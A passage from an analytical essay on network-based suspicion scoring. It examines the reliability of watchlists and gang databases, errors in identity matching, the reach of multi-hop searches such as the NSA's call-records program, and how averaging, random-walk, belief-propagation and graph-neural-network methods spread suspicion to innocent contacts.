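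Losing a place in the fast lane is a minor penalty, and asking a visa applicant about a spouse's activities is arguably reasonable. But the exceptions are listed under the same heading as everyone else, so a link-based system may use them as seeds. Anyone who imports such a list should keep each record's category and leave the exceptions out of the seeds.

### What the auditors found

The most detailed public audits are now old. In 2007 the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General tested 105 records that had gone through the screening center's routine quality checks and found that 38% still contained errors or inconsistencies. An error in a record doesn't necessarily mean the person was wrongly listed.

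The center's staff had also found 2,682 records that reached no screening system. Of these, 2,118 should not have been on the watchlist, and 8 belonged there and needed new nominations. The auditors found 12 other records missing from at least one system that should have had them. In total, at least 20 known or suspected terrorists were missing from systems where officers should have been able to find them.

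For *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), the inspector general's auditors followed 216 terrorism investigations from beginning to end, comparing the paper files with the watchlist records. The FBI's offices in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis had opened or closed these investigations between October 2005 and March 2008.

In 15% of the investigations, the FBI had not nominated people whom its own policy required it to nominate. There were 35 such people, one of whom another agency had listed. The FBI also failed to remove the subject in 8% of the closed cases and was late in 72%. Agents failed to update the record in 67% of the cases where they had learned new identifying details. Several people whose names matched those of unlisted or late-listed suspects tried to cross the US border while the names were missing from the list.

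An incomplete starting list also makes a search find fewer hidden members. If the city's police had 17 seeds instead of 20, the one-link rule would reach about 62% of hidden members instead of 68.5%.

The 2009 audit found that 35% of the 68,669 watchlist identities that came from the FBI, about 24,000, belonged to cases without a current terrorism classification. Some of these cases had an outdated terrorism code, and others had a code unrelated to terrorism. This figure is the audit's best known, and it is easy to misread. In a sample, the auditors found many people whom the FBI had been right to list at first but should have removed when it closed the case. One former suspect stayed on the list for nearly five years after the case closed.

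The 35% is the share of records tied to the wrong kind of case. It is not the share of innocent people on the list, or even a minimum or maximum for it, because an agent can file a dangerous man under an outdated code and an innocent man can have an open terrorism case under a current one. The figure also counts identities rather than people, so a person with four aliases could appear four times.

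More recent public evidence comes mainly from complaints. GAO found 289 complaints by US citizens, nationals and permanent residents between December 2021 and September 2023 that concerned the watchlist. In 21 of them, officials had confused the traveller with someone else. The other 268 people were on the list, and reviewers removed 88 of them, or about a third, so unjustified or outdated entries evidently still occur. That share can't be applied to the whole watchlist, because people who complain are not a random sample and most people on the list are foreigners. GAO's examples of reasons for removal include a person who "severs ties" with a suspect, which suggests that such ties helped to justify some of the listings.

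### Gang databases

Police gang databases have often had loose rules for adding people. CalGang, which police forces across California shared, listed about 150,000 people in the mid-2010s. An officer could generally add anyone who met two of a set of criteria, which included associating with documented gang members and spending time in gang areas. A boy could meet both by walking home through a gang area with a brother who was a documented member. The boy's own entry could then count towards adding a friend who walked with him.

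In 2016, the California State Auditor checked entries in CalGang, a database of suspected gang members, against the original police records. It reviewed the entries of 100 people at four agencies and found inadequate support for 13 of them. Of the 563 criteria that officers had recorded for these people, 23% lacked support. The wider database listed 42 people as less than a year old when officers entered them, and 28 of the 42 were recorded as having admitted to being gang members.

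The 13% is closer to what a buyer needs than the FBI's 35%, because the auditor tested whether the evidence met the database's own rules. Because the auditor checked only 100 people, the true figure for those agencies could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 21%. The 13% also excludes people who met the rules only because of who their friends were.

London's Gangs Matrix gave suspected gang members a score for the risk of violence. In November 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Metropolitan Police's use of it had broken data protection law. The Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders. If such a list supplies the seeds, the program will spread suspicion to a stabbed teenager's family and school friends. Some boroughs also kept informal lists of people whom the police had already removed from the Matrix,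 so removing a name centrally did not remove it from every list. The force closed the Matrix in 2024.

### Widening the definition of a threat

A seed list can also grow because a government changes what it looks for. The White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-7, was issued after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Its stated aim is to investigate and disrupt networks that "foment political violence" before anyone is hurt. It directs the FBI's joint terrorism task forces to look beyond attackers to the funders, officers and employees of organisations that sponsor or "aid and abet" them. It also asks the Treasury to trace the money and tells the attorney general to identify behaviours, "recurrent motivations" and other signs that such groups share.

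Much of this concerns conduct, and investigators have good reason to trace the payment when someone knowingly pays for an attack. But the memorandum also lists "common threads" behind the violence, including anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and extremism on migration, race and gender. The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use Domestic Terrorism to Target Nonprofits and Activists* objects that these labels cover constitutionally protected beliefs with no connection to a crime. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Federal strategy on domestic terrorism includes focus on nonprofit foundations*, told clients that politically active nonprofits and their donors would face scrutiny, particularly those with foreign donors or campaigns on race, immigration or gender.

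The critics have the stronger case on the arithmetic here. A view that one adult in five holds can have a lift of at most 5, and political violence is far too rare for a lift of 5 to identify anyone.

The watchlist rules forbid nominating someone solely for protected speech or belief. People are more likely to reach the list through an investigation. In 2009, FBI policy required agents to nominate the subject of every full domestic terrorism investigation, and field offices could also nominate people under preliminary investigation. If similar rules still apply, any instruction that leads the FBI to open more such cases also produces more seeds. The memorandum's priorities for domestic terrorism include politically motivated trespass and civil disorder.

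A wider definition can even make a link-based system look more accurate. Suppose the city's police count anyone who has joined an unlawful protest as a threat. Protesters know each other, so perhaps 30 of a protester's 150 contacts have joined one too. A search of that protester's contacts then has a precision of 20%, ten times that of the search for the violent group, yet it may find no violent people. A buyer told that precision has risen should ask whether the definition of a threat has changed.

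### People who are not on the list

We don't know whether people outside the list are innocent. If a tester treats them all as innocent, the 55 hidden members that the one-link rule finds in the city will all count as false alarms. A model trained on the same data with the same labels will learn to give low scores to people like them.

Tax authorities have the same problem, because they know about fraud only where they have looked. Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*, studied firms in a regulated part of the Greek energy market. They combined each firm's reported figures with several kinds of links between firms. Their method, positive-unlabelled learning, treats firms with confirmed fraud as positive cases and all the others as unknown. In the terms used here, its central assumption is:

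chance of being on the list = chance of being a threat × (1 − miss rate)

If the list is equally likely to miss any fraudulent firm, its omissions lower every score by the same factor and don't change the ranking. An authority can therefore decide which firm to inspect first without knowing how much fraud it has missed.

Some evidence suggests that this works. Inspectors had already revisited two of the six firms that the model ranked highest, and both had broken the rules. The tax authority chose the other four for inspection. But two firms is a small sample. If only half of the top-ranked firms were fraudulent, the same result would still occur a quarter of the time.

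Estimating how many threats are missing is much harder. In a small artificial example, Bourazas and colleagues hid 10 of 30 fraudulent cases, a miss rate of 33%. The model began with an assumed rate that averaged 24%, and its estimate after using the data was 23%, so the data provided almost no information about the miss rate.

The method also assumes that every confirmed case is correct and that every offender is equally likely to be caught. These are reasonable starting points for tax inspections but not for a watchlist, because its entries are only suspicions and agencies find more people where they search more. Suppose 50 of the city's members live in the east and 50 in the west, but the police patrol the east more heavily and know 16 members there and only 4 in the west. A model that assumes the police miss 80% of members in both areas will estimate that 80 live in the east and 20 in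 the west. If the police found their seeds by following links, the model will also learn that threats are people with links to known threats, and it will overlook members who lack those links.

The paper's simulations included cases where detection depended on a firm's characteristics, and the ranking held up well. That is encouraging for tax fraud, where an authority can also inspect some firms at random to learn what it has been missing. Random checks are hardly an option for the violent group, because investigators would have to look into about 12,500 residents to find one hidden member.

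### How to audit a seed list

A US House bill, published on Bill Sponsor, would require the Department of Homeland Security to check that each new nomination is "free from error" and to audit its nominations of US citizens and residents every year. These checks would catch wrong dates and misquoted reports, but they could still pass a record that says only, and accurately, that a man is a suspect's brother.

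An auditor can test for that by drawing 200 entries at random and having two people review each one separately. If 15% of the entries fail a check, the figure for the whole list is probably within five percentage points of that. The checks are these:

- Source: open the original record, note who supplied it, and find out whether a second report is independent or only repeats the first. If nobody can produce the original, the entry fails.
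- Date: record when the event happened, when someone last reviewed the entry, and whether the investigation is still open.
- Conduct: write one sentence about something the listed person did. "Is an associate of" does not count.
- Association: cross out everything that describes a relationship or another person's actions. If the rest no longer meets the list's own standard, count the entry as listed by association alone, and report the share of such entries.
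- Chain: for each of those entries, look up the person at the other end of the link and apply the conduct check to them as well.
- Omissions: draw a separate sample of open investigations and count the people who should be on the list but are not.

The next step is to apply the association check to every seed the program uses, remove those that fail, and run the search again. The flags that disappear belong to people who were suspected only because they knew someone the agency had listed for knowing someone else.

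## Checking identities and links

Even with a sound starting list, the program that flagged Mara had to identify Jonas correctly. Suppose the lease names her flatmate only as "J. Keller", and the family record lists Jonas as Emil Keller's brother. The program has to decide whether J. Keller and Jonas are the same man. Deciding whether two records refer to the same person is called identity matching, and every link in a chart depends on it.

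### Merging two people and splitting one

A false merge treats two people as one. For example, if Mara's flatmate is really Jan Keller, Mara has no connection with Emil. A split treats one person as two, perhaps because he has two phones or spells his name differently on two forms. Requiring closer agreement between records reduces false merges but splits more people, so a buyer needs to know both error rates.

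Even intelligence agencies struggle to tell how many people their records concern. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence agencies, explains in its *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities* for 2018 why it cannot say how many people the FBI's demands for phone and financial records concern. Records for three accounts may list one subscriber or three, because people give false names, or use a middle initial for one account and omit it for the next. In one set of phone records from 2018, the National Security Agency (NSA) counted 19.4 million phone numbers, 7.3 million SIM cards and 5.3 million handsets, but none of these totals is a count of people.

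A split identity can make a rule that looks strict much less precise. In the invented city, the two-link rule had a precision of 84% when innocent contacts were scattered at random. If one of the 20 seeds is on the list under two spellings, and the program attaches his contacts to both, all 145 of his innocent contacts have two links and precision falls to about 13%. The rule also misses a hidden member who uses a different phone for each seed, since each number has only one link.

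The chance of a false merge grows with the length of a chain. Suppose 1% of the matches a program accepts are wrong. A three-hop chain needs three matches, and the chance that all of them are right is 0.99³, or about 97%. So about 3% of the people at the end of such chains are there by mistake.

A false merge near the seed adds far more wrong people than one at the end of the search. If everyone has 20 contacts and nobody shares any, one seed leads to 20 people, then 400, then 8,000. A false merge at the third hop adds one wrong person. At the first hop it adds 421 people, made up of a stranger, the stranger's 20 contacts and their 400 contacts. With 20 matches to make at the first hop and a 1% chance of error in each, about 18% of searches would include at least one stranger's whole branch of contacts.

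The 1% here is the share of accepted matches that are wrong. If a program instead wrongly matched 1% of its comparisons between different people, checking one name against a city of a million would return about 10,000 strangers. An average rate also doesn't show which people are wrongly matched most often. People with common surnames have more namesakes, so a tester should measure the rate separately for them.

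### What each kind of link can show

Once the program has identified the right people, someone still has to decide what the link between them means. A link is generally more informative if the person chose it, if it recurs, and if few innocent people have one like it. The table ranks six kinds of link by these criteria, from most to least informative. The order is a matter of judgment and can change with the offence. Payments matter more in a laundering case, and kinship matters more if a gang recruits cousins.

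| Kind of link | What it can show | Innocent explanation for the same record |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen and repeated contact | Two people know each other and keep in touch | Friendship, a love affair, a nurse who calls a patient every week |
| Payment | Money moved on a known date, in a known amount | Rent, a shared restaurant bill, a second-hand car |
| Being stopped together | Two people were in the same place at the same time | A lift to work, or a street where police stop any group of young men |
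| Kinship | A lasting tie, usually well documented | Birth, and the two may not have spoken for years |
| Shared address or employer | Two people had a chance to meet | A hostel, a large block of flats, a warehouse with 2,000 staff |
| One group chat | Somebody had both phone numbers | A school class, a football team, a residents' group |

Kinship ranks low as evidence of guilt, even though the records of it are rarely wrong. A birth certificate proves that Jonas and Emil are brothers much more firmly than a call log proves that two people are friends, but neither brother chose the relationship. A program that stores one confidence figure for each link won't separate how certain the link is from how much it suggests guilt, so it will treat a well-documented family tie as a strong sign of guilt.

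Dates can change the meaning of any link. If Jonas moved out of his brother Emil's flat five years before Emil sold his first rifle, their shared address is very weak evidence that Jonas was involved in smuggling. Details can turn a link into evidence of conduct. A fixed monthly payment to a landlord is rent, but paying a van-hire firm on Emil's instructions the day before a shipment is an act that may have helped him smuggle.

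### How far a search reaches

Even one hop can greatly expand a search. Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2018), in *Detrimental Network Effects in Privacy*, calculated that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica collected 68 million Facebook profiles from 270,000 compromised accounts, or about 250 profiles per account.

The usual estimate of how many people a longer search reaches multiplies by the number of contacts per person at each hop. If everyone has 40 contacts, two hops lead to 1,600 people and three hops to 64,000. The estimate is too high where contacts overlap, but too low where hubs, phone numbers with a great many links, connect strangers.

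Phone records provide the best test of this. For years the NSA held records of Americans' calls in bulk. An analyst with reasonable suspicion about a number could trace calls up to three hops from it, and one call in the past five years was apparently enough to make a hop. *MetaPhone* (Mayer and Mutchler, 2013) used phone records from hundreds of volunteers to test how far such a search could go. Over 90% of the volunteers belonged to a single connected network, and on average more than 10% were just two hops from any given volunteer. The researchers had expected mostly separate groups, because only one pair of volunteers had ever called each other.

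The main reason was hubs, numbers in contact with many different people. T-Mobile's voicemail number alone connected 17.5% of the volunteers, and the company had over 45 million American subscribers. Skype's outgoing numbers, Google's verification calls and telephone spam connected many more. In Mayer and Mutchler's simulations, three-hop searches consistently reached a majority of the participants' numbers. PBS published a rough extrapolation that two hops from one number might reach 10% of American subscribers, but the volunteers did not represent the country, and the researchers gave no confidence limits for their results.

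A good objection to these figures comes from emptywheel's *Three-Hopping the Corporate Store, in Theory*, which pointed out that the NSA employed analysts to remove high-volume numbers such as T-Mobile's voicemail. Mayer and Mutchler had acknowledged in a footnote that court opinions mentioned this practice, but the opinions did not require it. Their figures therefore describe what the rules allowed, and the NSA's actual searches may have been much smaller.

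Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act, which limited searches to two hops. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell published a larger study in 2016, using records of more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts from 823 volunteers. Hines reports in *Study Reveals Exactly How Easy It Is for the NSA to Spy* that they concluded the old rules had given analysts legal access to the records of most of the US population. Under the new rules, one seed would give access to the records of about 25,000 subscribers.

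Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016) adds that the figure of 25,000 holds even without nationwide hubs. It corresponds to a believable average of about 158 contacts per person over the 18 months that a search could cover. Mutchler told Stanford News (2016) that a shorter time window would reduce the reach further. System designers can use a date limit to remove old and accidental contacts while keeping current ones.

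The official counts look far larger:

| Year | Targets | Call records received | Records per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151,230,968 | 3.6 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534,396,285 | 13.4 million |
| 2018 | 11 | 434,238,543 | 39.5 million |

A few people can produce a great many call records. ODNI gives the example of a search on one target that reaches six other phones. If each of the six links has 500 calls and each call leaves two records, the search returns 6,000 records for seven phone numbers. The same record can also arrive more than once.

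The count of phone numbers is more informative. The 19.4 million numbers mentioned above came from this program between 23 May and 31 December 2018. That averages about 1.8 million for each of the 11 targets. The true average is probably lower, since orders approved in 2017 were still producing records, but it would have to be about 70 times lower to match the estimate of 25,000. The NSA's count includes foreign numbers and businesses that make marketing calls, and a target can have several phones. Marketing numbers are hubs that inflate a search, so they may explain much of the gap.

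In 2018 NSA analysts noticed irregularities in the program's data from phone companies, including records the agency had no authority to receive. Ben Huebner, ODNI's civil liberties chief, later explained that a mistake at the first hop also brought in the wrong records at the second (Martin 2019). The NSA could not separate the good records from the bad and deleted everything it had collected under the program's authority since 2015.

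The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2020 that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and led to 15 intelligence reports. Two of these gave the FBI information it did not already have. The FBI looked into a person named in one and took no further action, while the other led to an investigation. One useful lead might be worth $100 million if it stopped an attack, but there is no public record that it did.

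### Six points for a text message

In March 2025 the US government used the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law, to deport Venezuelans whom it accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. The Office of the Attorney General's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) contains a scoring form for deciding who is a member. Michigan Public (2025) described it as a checklist of 20 observations in six categories, worth between 2 and 10 points each. A person who scores 8 or more counts as a member. If a person scores 6 or 7, an officer may reach the same conclusion after consulting a supervisor and government lawyers.

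Some of the observations concern serious conduct, such as a conviction for activity related to the gang (10 points) or taking part in crimes with its members (6 points). But written messages to known members also score 6, and the form's wording covers messages that merely communicate with them. Doing business with the gang, for instance by laundering its money, scores only 2, a third as much as an everyday text message to a member.

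ASISTA's *Alien Enemies Act Alert* (2025), from a legal advocacy group for immigrants, warned that coincidental contact could easily add up to 8 points. On the form, a man who rents a room in a flat with two gang members would get 6 points for texting them, 2 for living with them, 2 for appearing in a group photo and 2 more if they are often seen together under surveillance. These links are not independent, so a single tenancy can produce 12 points.

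As a safeguard for weak cases, the officer must consult a supervisor and the lawyers if all the points come from the Symbolism and Association categories, even when the total is 8 or more. But the form puts messages in a different category, Documents and Communications, so the tenant reaches 8 points with his texts and address alone without triggering this consultation. A supervisor must still approve the result, and may ask for more information or an interview.

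The government defended its decisions. Tom Homan, the president's immigration czar, said that officials had investigated the men "at the highest level" and that he was confident they were gang members (WLRN, 2025). According to Reason's *Deported for Innocent Tattoos?*, the administration said it had verified that all the Venezuelan deportees had connections to the gang. The form may not have been the only evidence in each case, and some of the evidence may be secret. But the tenant also has a connection to the gang, so verifying a connection does not establish membership.

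Immigration officials and the secretary of state also acknowledged that many of the deportees had no criminal record. They could still have been gang members, since gangs recruit people whom the police have never caught, but the case against them had to rest on something else. WLRN described a make-up artist who scored fewer than 8 points and whom the government deported because of his tattoos.

The guidance gives no basis for its point values. To justify 6 points for a message, someone would have to compare confirmed members with Venezuelans from the same neighbourhoods who are not members, and count how many in each group had texted a member. The form also does not define a "known member". If one man's score is enough to make him a known member, a link to him can then add points to his flatmate's score.

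### Deciding that two accounts have one owner

Online platforms and financial investigators often use links to identify who owns an account. A weak link can lead them to merge two people's identities and blame one person for the other's conduct.

YouTube's *Channel or account terminations* extends a ban to all of a person's existing and future channels, and to any that repeatedly or prominently feature them. This is sensible, because a banned person could otherwise just open another channel. In November 2025, a technology presenter known as Enderman lost a channel with over 350,000 subscribers. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the notice for his second channel called it "linked" to a terminated channel. The terminated channel was Japanese and had copyright strikes, and he said he had nothing to do with it. He later got his channel back, as did a couple of others who had complained of the same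 problem.

YouTube said on 13 November that its staff had reviewed hundreds of social media posts and the channels they concerned, upheld the vast majority of the terminations and overturned a handful, according to PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals*. The company also said its systems had no bugs or known issues. This is decent evidence against a widespread failure, but it does not give an error rate for links, because the review covered terminations in general and only cases that had drawn public complaints. A matching system can also work as designed and still treat some strangers as the same person.

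Bitcoin investigators face a similar problem on a larger scale. A bitcoin address is like an account number without a name, and one person may have thousands. Investigators therefore use clustering, which groups addresses that seem to have the same owner. The best-known method, based on co-spending, assigns addresses to one owner if a single transaction spends coins from all of them, since spending from an address requires its secret key.

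Addresses that appear together in one transaction may belong to several people who combined their payments, which some do for privacy. Analysts try to recognise such transactions and leave them out, but they can miss some. When addresses A and B appear together in one transaction, and B and C in another, the software assigns all three to one owner. A single missed transaction can therefore merge two large clusters of addresses belonging to unrelated people.

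The reliability of this method was at issue in United States v. Sterlingov, the prosecution of a man accused of running Bitcoin Fog, a service that obscured where bitcoins came from. The government relied partly on Reactor, Chainalysis software that the defence lawyer called "a black box algorithm". Elizabeth Bisbee, the company's head of investigations, testified that she could not give the court statistical error rates for Reactor and did not know of peer-reviewed papers on its accuracy, according to CoinDesk's *Chainalysis Investigations Lead Is Unaware of Scientific Evidence the Surveillance Software Works* (2023).

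Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence in February 2024. He cited widespread academic approval of the clustering methods, Fortune (2024) reported, and anyone can check a particular cluster by hand against the public record of transactions. He also noted that the prosecution did not depend on Reactor alone. The other evidence included items found in Sterlingov's possession, forum posts, internet addresses and conventional tracing, according to Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024). A jury convicted Sterlingov in March.

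That was a reasonable use of a method with an unknown error rate, but it sets a limited precedent. Fortune suggested that a case built on clustering alone might have ended differently. Before this court accepted clusters as evidence, others had accepted them as leads. Those earlier rulings mostly considered whether such analysis could support a search warrant, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* explains, and a warrant requires less certainty than a conviction.

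An unmeasured error rate may still be low. *Chainalysis, The Theranos Of Blockchain Forensics?*, a Bitcoin Magazine article openly hostile to Chainalysis, described an expert report from the rival firm CipherTrace that alleged mistakes in Bisbee's analysis and Reactor's methods. But Fortune's account indicates that an opposing expert retracted their testimony, so the allegations carry little weight.

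Testers can measure the error rate of address clustering when police seize an online service's servers, because the wallet files list the addresses that belonged to the service. A tester runs the clustering without seeing that list, then counts the addresses that the software wrongly included (false merges) and those it missed (splits). The result applies only to services that handle their coins in a similar way, so one good score does not show that the clustering is accurate for every kind of wallet.

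### Rules for recording and following links

Each link should keep its type, date, source and confidence when it moves from one system to another. Mara's link would read: "shared lease, since March 2024, from the letting agency's register; 70% confidence that J. Keller is Emil's brother, based on surname and initial". An official who reads this knows what to check first. The program should also use the 70% in later steps instead of treating the match as certain. If the next match in the chain has a confidence of 90%, confidence in the whole chain is 63% at most, and that figure doesn't account for whether sharing a flat means anything.

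Analysts need to deal with hubs before counting links or hops. They can sort all phone numbers, addresses and accounts by how many people each connects, and identify the top few hundred. Voicemail systems, delivery firms and hostels should not count as links between people. For smaller hubs, the program can divide the weight of a shared contact by the number of people who have it, so a phone that 4 people call counts for a quarter and a shop that 400 people call counts for almost nothing. The search can still reach the shop, in case a gang member runs it, but should not continue through it to the other customers. The list of hubs needs regular updates because spammers change their numbers.

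A limit on hops needs a precise definition. "Two hops" can mean that a program only identifies the people two hops away, or that it also collects their full records, which reveal the people at the third hop. If each person has 40 contacts, a search that collects full records for three hops covers about 64,000 people, whose records contain about 2.5 million numbers.

The invented city example suggests stopping at the first hop. If contacts are scattered at random, a second hop reaches nearly all of the 25 hidden members that the first hop missed, but it also reaches about 355,000 innocent residents. A person found only at the second hop has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of being a member, slightly lower than a randomly picked resident's.

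The default limit should be one hop. If an investigator finds that a first-hop contact has done something suspicious, that person can become a seed for a new search, provided they pass the same conduct check as every other name on the list.

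## Turning links into a score

Counting links to seeds treats all of Emil's contacts alike. Many programs go further and pass suspicion along the links, round after round, until everyone in the network has a score. A five-person network is enough to show how the main methods do this and where they go wrong.

This example again uses Emil as the seed, with his brother Jonas and Jonas's flatmate Mara. It adds Lena, a friend of both flatmates, and Ruth, who works with Lena. The five links are Emil–Jonas, Jonas–Mara, Jonas–Lena, Mara–Lena and Lena–Ruth. Emil is a smuggler, and the other four are innocent.

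### Averaging the neighbours

The simplest method gives each person the average score of the people they have links to:

score = sum of (link weight × neighbour's score) ÷ sum of link weights

A link's weight can be the number of times two people have been in contact, but here every link has a weight of 1. The program fixes Emil's score at 1, starts everyone else at 0 and recalculates their scores each round.

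| Round | Jonas | Mara | Lena | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The innocent people's scores all rise until even Ruth, three hops from Emil, scores almost the same as he does. Emil's score of 1 is the only fixed score in the network, so repeated averaging pulls all the others towards it. Stopping early keeps the scores lower, but they then depend on when the program stops.

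Including one person known to be innocent changes the other people's scores. If the airport has vetted Ruth and the program fixes her score at 0, Jonas's score settles at 0.625, Mara's at 0.5 and Lena's at 0.375. A watchlist only supplies names to fix at 1, so names to fix at 0 have to come from another source.

The formula also leaves out anything a person did. A program can account for conduct by giving people different starting scores, but the links may outweigh them. Researchers tried this method, which they called "suspicion scoring", on eleven simulated terrorist networks in 2005. In eight of the networks, even near-perfect separate evidence about individuals made no visible difference because the seeds' fixed scores outweighed it. The rankings were still useful when about a quarter of the seeds were wrong, but they were worse than chance when two-thirds were.

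### Following a random walker

Random walk with restart, also known as personalised PageRank, imagines a walker who starts at Emil. At each step the walker follows a random link with a probability of 80% and otherwise jumps back to Emil. A person's score is the share of time the walker spends with them:

r = 0.2e + 0.8Wr

Here r is the list of scores, e is 1 for Emil and 0 for everyone else, and W splits each person's score equally among their contacts. After one step, the walker is with Jonas 80% of the time. After two steps, the walker is with Emil 41% of the time, Mara and Lena 21% each, and Jonas 16%. In the long run, the scores are 0.34 for Jonas, 0.29 for Emil, 0.18 for Lena, 0.14 for Mara and 0.05 for Ruth.

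Jonas outranks Emil, the actual smuggler, because Jonas has three contacts and Emil has one. Lena and Mara both know Jonas and each other, but Lena ranks higher because she also knows Ruth, who sends the walker back to her. If Lena ran a shop and had ten customers like Ruth, she would score 0.23 and Mara 0.09, with no change in what either of them had done.

Dividing each score by the person's number of contacts again puts Mara ahead of Lena, 0.070 to 0.062. Averaging has the opposite bias, because harmless contacts lower a person's score. If Mara gets the airport job and gains eight vetted colleagues as contacts, her average falls from 0.5 to 0.06. Someone has to decide whether having many contacts should count for or against a person, because the links don't show which is right.

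Weighting links differently could help, but most random-walk methods in security give every link the same weight, according to *Graph-based Security and Privacy Analytics via Collective Classification with Joint Weight Learning* (2018). By contrast, a system called Íntegro first uses each account's own features to estimate how likely the account is to be a victim, meaning a harmless account linked to a harmful one.

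### Belief propagation and its echo

Belief propagation works with odds. Suppose that two linked people are both smugglers or both innocent nine times out of ten. That is far too strong for most human relationships, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The program treats Emil as certainly guilty and starts everyone else at even odds. It then sends a number, called a message, along each link in both directions:

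message = (9 × sender's odds + 1) ÷ (sender's odds + 9)

A person's odds are their starting odds multiplied by all the messages they receive. When the program calculates Jonas's message to Mara, it leaves out her message to him, so that her own score does not come straight back to her.

Emil's message to Jonas is 9, which makes Jonas's odds 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If Mara and Lena had never met, Jonas's message to each of them would be 82 ÷ 18, or about 4.6, giving each a probability of 82%. Given the assumptions, these answers would be exact because the network would have no loops.

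The friendship between Mara and Lena completes a loop. The program passes suspicion from Jonas to Mara, then to Lena and back to Jonas, and counts the returning suspicion as new evidence.

| | If Mara and Lena had never met | Program's answer with the loop | Correct answer with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 90% | 98.6% | 90% |
| Mara | 82% | 96% | 88% |

The correct answers come from working through every combination of guilt and innocence. Jonas's odds rose from 9:1 to about 70:1 because two of his friends know each other. Judea Pearl, who invented belief propagation, warned against using it indiscriminately on networks with loops, as Gatterbauer, Günnemann and colleagues (2014) note in *Linearized and Single-Pass Belief Propagation*. On such networks, it may also never settle on an answer. People still use it because it often gives accurate results in practice.

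A linear version fixes the problem of settling. Koutra, Ke and colleagues (2011), in *Unifying Guilt-by-Association Approaches*, developed one for two classes, and Gatterbauer and colleagues extended the idea to any number. With only threats and innocent people, the later equation becomes:

b = e + 2hAb − 4h²Db

Here b is how far each person's score lies above or below 50%, and e is that distance at the start. A records who is linked to whom, D records how many links each person has, and h is the strength of a link, so that linked people match with a probability of ½ + h. The middle term adds up the neighbours' scores. The last term, which Gatterbauer and colleagues call "echo cancellation", subtracts suspicion that goes from one person to another and straight back. With weak links (h = 0.1), Jonas ends up with 19% of Emil's starting distance if the program includes this term and 23% if it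 doesn't. But the term can't cancel suspicion that returns through a third person.

Koutra and colleagues open their paper with a man called Smith, several of whose friends have committed petty thefts, and suggest that most people would not be surprised if he were "a hardened criminal". Like Jonas's 98.6%, this conclusion is worse than any of the evidence for it. They also prove that random walks, belief propagation and semi-supervised learning, which includes neighbour averaging, all lead to a similar matrix problem, so switching between them is unlikely to fix faults that come from the links.

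Using each link at most once removes the echo. Gatterbauer and colleagues' single-pass method would ignore the link between Mara and Lena, since both are the same distance from Emil. In their experiments, its classifications were similar to the linear version's, with an accuracy above 98.6%. So the echo may hardly affect which label a program chooses, but it matters much more when someone reads the score as a probability.

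### Learning the weights

A graph neural network learns from labelled examples how much each neighbour should count. Each person starts with a list of features, such as the number of parcels they send abroad. Each layer of the network replaces that list with a weighted mix of the neighbours' lists, often including the person's own, and a final step turns the mix into a score. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels.

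Suppose smugglers' brothers are rarely smugglers in the training data, so the network gives Emil a weight of only 0.1 in Jonas's mix. Emil's value for the feature "is on the list" is 1, so Jonas receives 0.1 after one layer. If Jonas makes up half of Mara's mix, she receives 0.05 after two. With plain averaging, they received 0.33 and 0.17. If the police had built the list by investigating smugglers' brothers, the network would instead learn that such brothers are often smugglers and give Emil a larger weight.

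Adding layers brings in people further away, but it also makes everyone's features more alike. This problem, called over-smoothing, resembles round 50 of the averaging table. *Inductive Inference of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees on Graphs for Insurance Fraud Detection* (Vandervorst, Deprez and colleagues, 2025) avoids it by using decision trees that keep the details of each path through the network separate. The method matched or beat leading alternatives on insurance data. An investigator can also trace each prediction to particular people and links, so an official using such a program could see that Mara's score came from the lease.

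### Where the method works

These methods have their best record against malicious software. *Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011) describes a system at the security company Symantec that judges files by the computers they appear on. It connected 903 million files to 48 million computers through 37 billion links. With the false positive rate set at 1%, it caught 87.1% of the malicious files that had appeared on at least four computers. It caught 48% of those on two or three computers, which the researchers considered too low to be useful. About 850 million of the files had appeared on just one computer.

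The echo also occurred in Polonium. When the program passed file scores directly back to the machines, it set off an "undesirable chain reaction" that changed the file scores dramatically. To avoid this, Chau and colleagues put the file scores into the separate formula that calculated each machine's reputation. In use, Polonium raised the detection rate of Symantec's existing tools by 10 percentage points.

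Symantec's later system, AESOP, links files that tend to appear on the same machines. Tamersoy, Roundy and Chau (2014), in *Guilt by Association*, reported that it caught 99.61% of malicious files with a false positive rate of 0.01%. They tested it on unlabelled files that Symantec went on to label within three months, 774 of them malicious and 17,997 harmless. A rate of 0.01% among 17,997 files is only one or two mistakes, too few to measure the rate precisely. A larger test on files that already had labels gave similar results.

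AESOP also discarded 40.6 million of the sample's 43.4 million files before scoring, because those files had no close companions or only unlabelled ones. This is a sensible way to avoid mistakes. A program for screening people could do the same and return "no usable evidence" for Ruth instead of a number.

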